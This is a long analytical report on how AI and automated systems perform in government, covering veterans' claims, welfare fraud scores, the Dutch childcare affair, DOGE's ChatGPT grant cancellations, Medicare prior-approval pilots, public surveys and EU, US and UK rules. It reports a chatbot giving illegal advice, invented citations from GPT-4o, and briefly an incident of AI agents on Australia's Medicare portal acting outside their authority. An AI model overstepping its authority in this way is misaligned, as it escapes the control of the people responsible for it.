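Another VA system, Automated Decision Support, prepares disability claims for a human rater. It collects medical records, searches them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. If the evidence seems insufficient, it orders a medical examination. VA introduced it in December 2021 and was using it on about 50,000 claims a month by April 2026. Published descriptions do not make clear whether it uses machine learning.

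In fiscal year 2021, VA recorded about 66,000 errors in gathering evidence for claims. In 2026 it recorded over 329,000, according to an Arizona State University newsroom investigation reported by KSL. A Democratic congressional aide and a lawyer for veterans blame the tool. VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors.

The dispute is hard to resolve because something else that changed over the same period could have produced the result, a problem called confounding. VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, and its press secretary says the number of denials appealed in this way quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so the growth in appeals could explain most of the increase even if VA's work got no worse.

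The share of appealed decisions that reviewers send back rose from 23% to 35%. More appeals would not by themselves change that share, but a change in who appeals could raise it even if the quality of decisions stayed the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 decisions are faulty in both years. In the first year, veterans appeal 20 of the faulty decisions and 67 of the sound ones, and reviewers send back the 20, or 23% of those appealed. In the later year, perhaps because lawyers have become better at spotting faults, veterans appeal 70 of the faulty decisions and 130 of the sound ones, and reviewers send back the 70, or 35%.

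VA prefers a measure that does not depend on appeals. It checks a sample of claims and calculates the share of individual medical conditions that staff decided correctly. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports a rate of 93.95%, the highest 12-month figure in two years. The rate for whole claims would be lower. If errors are independent, a claim with five conditions would be entirely correct only 73% of the time. The 93.95% figure also combines claims processed with the tool and claims processed without it.

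VA staff told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses details. In one 2025 appeal, the judges found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's service records. Fox News reports that the inspector general had earlier sampled 60 blood-pressure claims handled by VA's automated system and found wrong decisions in 27% of them. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 17% to 39%, and there was no comparison group of claims prepared by staff.

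VA could answer the question by randomly assigning eligible claims either to the tool or to staff who gather the evidence themselves. Experienced reviewers would then take a random sample from each group, including claims that nobody appealed, and search the complete files for missed evidence. They would not know whether the tool or staff had prepared each file. If staff miss something in 10% of claims, reviewing about 700 claims from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% with the tool.

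A weaker alternative would rely on the fact that VA introduced the tool for one medical condition and region after another. If the tool causes errors, they should rise for each condition when VA starts using it there, but not for conditions where VA hasn't started. VA would again have to measure errors in a random sample of claims. It plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027, and after that few claims processed without it will be left for either comparison.

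### How often risk scores are right

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is the best example here of a learned score that has performed well in use. It was three times as effective as random selection, and DWP tests it for bias and publishes an assessment. But DWP told MPs that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent. Instead, it estimates the amount of fraud in advances from its wider fraud statistics, which gave a range of £0m to £60m for 2024/25.

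The model directly saves about £1.5 million a year. If £60 million of fraud still gets through each year, the model stops less than 3% of the total, but if only £1 million does, it stops more than half. The share of fraud it misses is therefore almost unknown, although its advantage over random selection is fairly well established.

Pilot results can also fail to hold in full use. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that DWP justified an automated system for selecting Housing Benefit claims by citing a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases had the wrong payment. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that in the first three years of use, two out of three flagged claims were legitimate and over 200,000 people faced needless investigations.

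The odds that a flag was right fell by a factor of four, from 2 to 1 in the pilot to 1 to 2 in use. The system could have worked equally well in both periods if wrong payments had become rarer, for example falling from 20% of claims to 6%. Otherwise, either the system got worse or the pilot cases were unusual. The system may not have used machine learning, since the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counts only one machine-learning model in use at DWP.

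How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the agency does with it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that researchers built to decide which tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, should get help with rent. In a test on past data, 25 of the 100 tenants the model ranked highest became homeless within a year, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction. By the end of four years, 32 of the 100 had become homeless, including some who had been counted as wrongly flagged after the first year.

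Three in four flags were therefore wrong at one year, the same share as in the earlier fraud score example. In Allegheny, though, a wrongly flagged tenant would have been offered help, and often was in trouble anyway. If the money ran out, tenants lower on the list would have missed out.

A high success rate can mislead if the model predicts the wrong outcome. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in southern South America that covers 3.9 million children. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, but officials present its score as the risk that a child's rights are being violated. The auditors tested five possible outcomes and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best. The model rated children with national citizenship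 as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, although the auditors think migrant children are more likely to be in danger. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the data probably under-represent them.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment service, where staff use a commercial platform to find candidates for employers' shortlists. Women and men had almost the same results overall, but for jobs with middle salaries, women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men, just below the 0.8 benchmark that US regulators use as a warning sign. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the data. Their absence looks more like the effect of a rule or a gap in the records than of a slightly biased ranking.

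An audit's result can also depend on its date. The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so auditors examining those two years could have reached opposite conclusions about the same service.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much the software contributed to any of these gaps. The supplier did not disclose how it matches candidates, so it is unclear whether the platform uses machine learning. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. The employment service does not record whom each search leaves out or systematically collect the outcomes of its shortlists. Until it keeps these records, a new audit could measure unequal results again but not how often the service overlooks a suitable candidate.

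## Individual failures recorded by courts, inquiries and reporters

Courts, inquiries and reporters usually start with one error and trace its causes. They can establish who was harmed and how the error got past the people who should have stopped it, but rarely how often such errors happen. One failure is still enough to refute a claim that a system cannot fail in that way, and other agencies can check whether they have the same weakness.

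### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay years of childcare benefit. A machine-learning risk score played a part, but much of the damage came from rules and human decisions that would have done harm even without it.

The tax authority began using the score in 2013 to estimate how likely an application was to be wrong. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a particular parent's score was high. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

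The rules determined how much a flagged parent lost. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and the authority took the law to mean that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and a parent could document only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would cut the benefit by 2%, or €160, but the authority would demand all €8,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

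Staff also made harmful decisions that did not depend on the score. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it. They labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and those parents could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

An unbiased score would have spread the investigations more fairly, but a parent could still have ended up €8,000 in debt over a missing €200. The courts should have been a check on the rule, but they upheld it for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Later that month the government offered each affected parent at least €30,000, and in January 2021 it resigned. The affair is strong evidence that an agency can use nationality in a risk score for years. However, the number of victims is a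 poor measure of the harm the score did, because investigators identified many of them in other ways.

### A chatbot and two reports

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found that some of its answers said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question, so an official who got the right answer once could not assume that the next person would too.

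The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning that its answers could be wrong. Business owners must therefore check the answers themselves, although they ask because they don't know the rules. A business that follows the advice risks a fine, and its workers may lose their tips. The reporters' tests show that the chatbot gave the advice, but not that any business acted on it. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down.

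In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court ruling. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

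The department may be right about that, since a conclusion can be true even if its references are false. But a reader who relied on those references had less reason to believe it than the report suggested. The check that failed was also an easy one, since anyone with a library catalogue can find out in minutes whether a book exists. Finding out whether a real book supports a claim requires reading it, so invented references may be the easiest part of a larger problem to detect.

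The same fault was found in August 2026 in the report on Australia's trial of age-verification technology, which tested software for keeping children off certain online services. Measurements from such a trial do not depend on the report's references, so the fault is better evidence of how carefully people checked the report than of whether the software works.

### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, museums and documentaries. A federal judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) calls the cancellations the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

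Two members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They wanted a yes or no and a short explanation, all in under 120 characters, and did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

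*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) gives examples of ChatGPT's output. For a study of how the plastics industry influenced local policy, ChatGPT's whole explanation was "#DEI". It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873, because the massacre had affected Black civil rights.

The government argued that these answers only provided "context" for people's decisions. The court found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers along with their reasons, so the classifications were the government's own. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the judge calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Under this ruling, which other courts need not follow, an agency that uses a model to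 supply evidence can be responsible for that evidence as if its own staff had written it.

The usual safeguard would have been a decision by the official whom the law puts in charge. But DOGE put the acting chairman's signature on the cancellation letters, and Congress had given DOGE no power to end the grants. The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from terminating the grants, but did not order immediate payment. By then, grant holders had gone without the money for over a year.

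A more accurate model would not have prevented any of this. The users asked whether a grant related to DEI "at all", and "yes" is a defensible answer for a film about a racist massacre. The model did roughly what its users wanted, but they were not entitled to set that aim. In this report's terms, this was a failure of value alignment even where the model followed its instructions perfectly.

Ascher, a lawyer who writes on administrative law, concludes that plans to hand regulatory decisions to language models "will not work". The ruling only weakly supports this conclusion, because the cancellations would have been just as unconstitutional if staff had sorted the grants by hand using the same question. It is also unclear how many cancellations depended on ChatGPT. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale, but the two staffers testified that they also cut grants to reduce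 debt.

The written questions and answers made the government's motive unusually easy to prove. No such record is public for the more famous claim that chatbots produced the formula behind the tariffs the US announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that matched the tariff rates, and several chatbots suggested the same one when people asked how to fix a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch repeats the claim but concedes that nobody can prove it. The match is weak evidence because the formula is so simple that an official could have thought of it without help. It divides a country's trade surplus with the US by its exports to the US, then halves the result.

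### Medicare approvals and an agent incident

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, has been testing a programme called WISeR in six states since January 2026. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment, and if they don't, the claim goes to medical review afterwards. Private contractors use AI to assess the requests. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment. A licensed clinician has to review every denial.

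The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records on the programme. The documents EFF published in October 2026 include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors in the first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the replies.

| Contractor and state | Problem CMS raised | Contractor's reply |
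|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three | Took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Technical problems that did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
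| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the released records |

Most of these are failures of administration, and a contractor using no AI could have made them too. The failed check was testing before launch. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to EFF. CMS kept to the start date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That protected patients from wrongful denials, at Medicare's expense, but doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits.

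The denials are harder to interpret. EFF reports that two contractors refused over 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of the refused requests to find out. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias. EFF's list of the records released so far mentions none, but CMS is still handing over documents.

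The way CMS pays contractors is a stronger reason for concern. They receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment if the patient wins on appeal, but poor quality scores cut their pay by only 5% to 10%. If the share were 10% and one in ten patients wrongly refused a $5,000 procedure won on appeal, a contractor would earn an average of $450 per wrongful refusal, or $405 with the largest quality penalty. It would earn nothing by approving the request. The contractors, which employ the human reviewers, therefore have a financial reason to want refusals, though this does not prove that any of them refused care for money.

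A study with a comparison group gives a better idea of the programme's effect. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a research letter in the medical journal JAMA that found use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful. Some may only have been delayed. If approvals were still adding four weeks at the end of June, about 15% of six months' procedures would have been pushed past the end of the study. The result also measures the effect of the whole programme, and human reviewers applying the same rules might have produced a similar fall.

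Accounts of the delays conflict. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to approve. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* gives an average turnaround of half a day by the programme's eleventh week, down from a peak of nine days. Both sides have a stake in the figures, and they may be measuring different periods. A contractor can count from when a request is complete, while a hospital also counts the weeks it spends on missing documents and appeals.

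*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) quotes doctors who describe patients waiting in pain for injections and a treatment for incontinence, and staff spending more time on appeals. CMS demanded fixes and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the programme in effect transfers some decisions to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. The Senate voted in July against considering a repeal, so the programme continues.

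An incident involving the online portal of Australia's separate public health scheme, also called Medicare, is one of the cases in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authority. It matters for alignment because it happened outside developers' tests, so it is harder to dismiss as the product of an artificial scenario. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but agencies should still restrict which records and functions an agent's account can reach, because an instruction to stay within bounds may not be enough.

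### Shared causes and unreported successes

In several of these cases, the people who should have caught the error had little information or little reason to look. Dutch staff did not know why the score had picked a parent, and DOGE's explanations were very short. Deloitte and the department could each assume that the other had checked the references. Medicare's contractors earn more when their reviewers refuse coverage. Most of the people harmed were outside the institution, and they had to prove it wrong before it would change anything.

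Machine-learning systems contributed to these failures most clearly by making it easy to produce official-looking text or to classify many cases without reading them closely. The worst instructions came from people, and better software would not have fixed the Dutch repayment rule or given DOGE the power to cancel grants.

These explanations are plausible, but failures alone cannot confirm them. If 80% of failed government systems had a rushed launch, but so did 80% of successful ones, haste would not explain the failures. Investigators would need to study successes as well, but people rarely hold inquiries into systems that worked.

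This selection effect also makes the number of reported failures a bad measure of risk. Suppose one tool handles a million cases and fails in 1 of every 10,000, while another handles 10,000 cases and fails in 1 of every 100. Each produces 100 failures. If each failure has a 1% chance of reaching the press, each tool has a 63% chance of at least one reported failure, although the second tool's failure rate is a hundred times the first's.

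Some failures are also much more likely than others to reach the press. Any reporter could test New York's chatbot by typing a question. The NEH grant holders included national associations that could afford to sue, and the lawsuit gave them access to DOGE's records. But if a wrong score puts a claimant's application at the bottom of a queue, the claimant may never learn that a score exists, and no one will complain when a system approves a fraudulent claim.

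The absence of scandal is therefore weak evidence that a system works. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' automated decisions on survivors' benefits had faults in nearly every case, but the extent of the faults became clear only when auditors drew a sample that included decisions nobody had complained about.

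## Surveys of the public and of people affected

Surveys can record what people would accept, including people who never complain and whom courts and reporters seldom hear from. They cannot establish whether a system works, because respondents rarely know how often it is wrong or even that it exists. In late 2024, only 18% of people in the UK had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025).

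Acceptance still matters in practice. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) point out in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* that people who need a benefit may not apply for it if they fear a false accusation of fraud. Surveys can also address how many extra mistakes people would accept in return for a quicker answer, which no test of software can settle.

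### What people expect of AI in government

In 2025 the OECD surveyed about 77,000 people in 38 countries and asked about AI in all but Brazil and Peru. Respondents read a short definition of AI, with Siri and Alexa as examples, then rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident and gives these averages for the 33 member countries.

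| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| People keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

For each outcome, about a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint or answered "don't know". On human oversight, for example, 37% were confident and 36% were not.

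In the OECD's survey, 35% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes, and another 25% about only one or two. The OECD concludes that most people are sceptical, and labels the first group "very skeptical". But that group would also include anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" every time, so the label covers both people who distrust government AI and people who have no opinion about it. The OECD also warns against treating the answers as fully informed, stable attitudes.

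The answers also seem to partly reflect people's views of government in general. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), 40% of people trust their national government, only slightly more than the 35% who, on the same scale, expect its AI to be fair. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident in 0.39 more of the six AI outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. The difference was smaller, 0.25, for people who thought that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes. Emissions have nothing to do with how an agency runs its software, so a general view of the government's competence probably explains much of both results, and a habit of choosing high numbers might too.

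The largest difference, 0.75 outcomes, was for people who expected their government to regulate new technology appropriately. This does not prove that regulation would win people over. In its notes on a similar analysis of trust in government, the OECD cautions that such correlations do not establish causes and that the influence probably runs both ways. The link with trust also does not hold when countries are compared. Most people in Norway and Iceland trust their national government, but the two countries are among the most sceptical about its use of AI.

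In most countries the respondents came from online panels of people who had signed up for market research. The survey company filled quotas for age, sex, education and region, a method that OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) describes as non-probability sampling. People who join online panels are probably more comfortable with computers than other people of the same age and education. Since people who knew more about AI were more confident about government use of it, the survey may overstate the public's confidence.

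### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

In their first two surveys, Dong and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and the Toulouse School of Economics, asked participants whether they would prefer an AI program or a public servant to decide a benefit claim. The AI would decide some weeks sooner but wrongly refuse more people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI) for 36 combinations of speed and error in the US and 20 in the UK. About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants (people receiving benefits at the time) predicted non-claimants' answers, and non-claimants predicted claimants' answers.

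| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful refusals that cancel out one week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' average rating, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' ratings | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
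| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (may be chance) |

In both the British and American surveys, people would accept about 0.2 points more error for each 1% cut in the wait. The British appear twice as tolerant of errors when the cut is measured in weeks, because a week was a quarter of the British wait but only an eighth of the American one.

These exchange rates compare how strongly speed and error each affect the rating. They do not show that people consent to more mistakes, because the rating may favour the public servant throughout. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants gave it an average rating of 45.4, which slightly favours the public servant. An AI that saved a week but raised wrongful refusals by 5 points would get about the same rating, so the average participant would still rather have a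 person decide.

An agency also couldn't copy the figures into a specification, because "5% more false rejections" is ambiguous. If public servants wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 eligible people, it could mean that the AI would wrongly refuse 10.5 or 15. The surveys also never included an AI that made fewer mistakes than staff, though some offices may have that option.

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a clear divide between claimants and everyone else. The gap in average ratings appeared in both countries, so it is fairly well established, but it is small compared with the differences within each group. Ratings of the equally good AI had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If the other ratings were as spread out, a randomly chosen claimant would be less favourable to AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time.

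In the third survey, of 800 Americans in December 2024, claimants cared about as much as non-claimants about wrongful refusals but much less about speed. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs, which differed in how much they shortened a 40-day wait and how far they raised a 30% rate of wrongful refusals. A 50% rise in wrongful refusals made claimants 58 points less likely to choose a program and non-claimants 64 points less likely. Halving the wait made claimants 11 points more likely to choose it and non-claimants 19 points more likely. This suggests that claimants' greater wariness does not come from a greater fear of wrongful refusals. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise, though the survey did not identify them.

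Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI even when the researchers paid for accurate predictions. The payment was small, at 3p for each prediction within 5 points of the truth, up to 60p. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past or who knew current claimants did not predict noticeably better. There is less support for the claim that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. It fits the British results, but in the first American survey the two groups were wrong by similar amounts, and in the third claimants misjudged how much non-claimants cared about errors.

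In the British survey, the researchers also told some participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed it, but their preferences hardly changed. Judged against the gap between claimants and non-claimants, the effect was about 2 points on the 100-point scale, and the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 4 points. The Max Planck Society reports that the information slightly increased trust, which is a stronger claim than the published test of preferences supports.

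By contrast, 65% of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said that appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI. But people are often poor judges of what would change their minds, and it is easy to agree that an appeal would be welcome. A successful appeal also comes too late to help a claimant pay rent that was due during the wait. These doubts don't weaken the case for a legal right of appeal, which is meant to correct wrong decisions whether or not it makes people like the system.

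### Who should set the error threshold

An average of public opinion can be the wrong target for a system that is meant to do what the people entitled to set its aims want. Suppose a department could halve its waiting times with a machine-learning system, and it asks the public what increase in wrongful refusals would cancel out the benefit. Based on the third survey's figures, non-claimants would answer about 15% and claimants about 10%. If claimants are a fifth of the public, the average is 14%. A department whose staff now wrongly refuse 10,000 eligible people a year would then allow another 1,400 wrongful refusals, 400 more than claimants would accept in exchange for the shorter wait.

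There is a good case for giving claimants' answers the most weight here, because people who apply are the ones who have to wait and who may be wrongly refused. The case is weaker for fraud checks, where taxpayers pay for the fraud that a system misses, and these surveys did not ask about fraud. Surveys cannot replace the law on who is entitled to a benefit. Claimants also disagree with one another, so combining their preferences raises the same problem as combining those of the whole public.

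A survey of current recipients can miss the people with most reason to object. The British survey classified people by whether they were receiving Universal Credit, so it would count someone whose claim the department had wrongly refused as a non-claimant. This is similar to the selective labels problem. An agency that wants to know what applicants will accept should therefore sample from all its applicants, including those it turned down.

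The gap between the affected and the general public also appears outside welfare. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Across the AI uses in the survey, people on lower incomes also tended to see less benefit relative to their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for other characteristics.

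Ordinary national surveys are too small to measure such gaps well. If 5% of adults receive a certain benefit, a sample of 2,000 will include about 100 of them, and any percentage for that group will have a margin of error of about 10 points. The Ada Lovelace Institute recruited extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds. Its 3,513 respondents came from a panel whose members were chosen at random, so its results are a better guide to British opinion than those from a panel of volunteers.

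### Whether attitudes change with experience

Officials might reply that people distrust what they have not tried, and that claimants will accept a system once it pays them sooner. The first two surveys by Dong and colleagues took place before ChatGPT was released, so opinions may well have changed since.

The OECD found some support for this view. About three in ten people who said they could explain AI to others were confident about at least five of the six outcomes, compared with about one in ten people who did not know the term. The difference remains after allowing for age and education, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't rule out that people who already like technology simply learn more about it.

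But the share of British people concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in late 2024, by which time 40% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that views of the benefits of most AI technologies stayed about the same over this period. Few people had heard of AI being used in welfare, so few can have been reacting to their own experience of it. Still, greater familiarity with AI in general did not make the public less concerned about this use. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* likewise reports that even people with good personal experiences of AI remain concerned about its effects on society.

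Government reassurance about AI may not change public attitudes much either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government and privacy concerns predicted their answers better than the information did.

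This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies followed the same people before and after a machine-learning system handled their claims. A department introducing a new tool could survey a random sample of applicants before and after their claims are handled, and report separately the answers of those it refused. Otherwise, if 95 in every 100 applicants get their money sooner, average approval of the system may rise even though the other 5, who most needed a correct decision, are wrongly refused.

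## What current rules require agencies to show

In the OECD's survey, people who expected their government to regulate new technology appropriately were noticeably more confident about its use of AI. That confidence is justified only if regulation makes agencies produce evidence that their systems work. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all expect testing before use and human oversight of important decisions. They differ in who has to supply the evidence, who checks it and what happens if it is missing.

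### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for listed purposes in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The list also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

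Suppose a company sells an agency a high-risk system for assessing benefit claims. Under Article 9, the company must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret and override its output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires the company to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

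The agency must then follow those instructions, assign overseers with the necessary competence and authority, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks (Article 26). For some uses, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27). People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation of the system's role (Article 86).

Defining thresholds in advance stops a provider from measuring 82% accuracy and then announcing that 80% was enough, but the provider can still choose 80% at the start. For most of the listed high-risk uses, Article 43 of the EU AI Act also lets providers assess their own systems' conformity with the Act, without an outside body.

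A public authority that develops an AI system for its own use can be both its provider and its deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Amsterdam would have been both for its welfare-fraud model, and might well have certified the model based on internal tests that its live pilot later contradicted.

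A declared accuracy figure has the same weakness, because it describes the cases the provider tested. In the theory of changed populations this is the source error, so the agency still has to find out how the system performs on its own claimants. The right to an explanation also depends on what staff can see. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the system did not show staff why a parent's score was high, so they could not have explained it.

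The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. An amending regulation delayed them, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says it rolled back nothing already in force. Nobody will know for some time what thresholds providers choose under Article 9, or whether the authorities accept them.

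### The American memorandum

US federal agencies already have to comply with their rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It gave agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI:

- testing before deployment
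- an impact assessment
- monitoring during use
- training for staff who operate the system
- human oversight
- human review and appeals for people affected, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

The impact assessment has to compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, which many evaluations of government AI fail to do. The agency can support this comparison with specific metrics or with "qualitative analysis", so it does not have to measure anything, and the memorandum sets no accuracy threshold. A reviewer who was not involved in development must look for gaps, but this person works for the same agency. Finally, a named individual signs to accept the risk.

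If a supplier withholds a system's code, model and data, the agency must test the system another way, for example by sending it queries or giving the supplier test cases to run. Giving the supplier the cases creates a risk that it will train the system on them, which OMB separately advises agencies to prevent. An agency could reduce this risk by using new cases and keeping the answers to itself.

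These requirements apply only to high-impact systems, meaning those whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services, among other things. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. But an agency could argue that a tool supplies only background information, much as the government told the court that ChatGPT had only provided "context" for cancelling humanities grants. If OMB presumes a use to be high-impact, the agency must justify such a claim in writing.

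An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, although OMB does not define "limited". The exemption is reasonable because agencies often get their evidence from pilots. But claimants in a live pilot can lose money, as they can under a permanent system, and they can opt out only "when possible".

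The memorandum also excludes software that follows only human-defined rules. This may leave out the Veterans Affairs software that granted survivors' benefits. Auditors estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault. Claimants need correct decisions just as much when software follows written rules as when it learns from data.

Neither the AI Act nor the memorandum would normally cover a model that advises on a nuclear crisis, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and the memorandum exempts national security systems.

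### British guidance

Britain relies mainly on guidance, alongside general laws such as equality law. In its AI Playbook, the government asks public bodies to identify objective measures for assessing outputs, but the Playbook sets no common measure or threshold. Public bodies also publish transparency records, which name the role responsible for a system and describe how people can have a decision reviewed or, where relevant, challenge it. Yorke notes that the template for these records allows a body to leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. An outsider could not tell from such a record whether a published test covered the same model.

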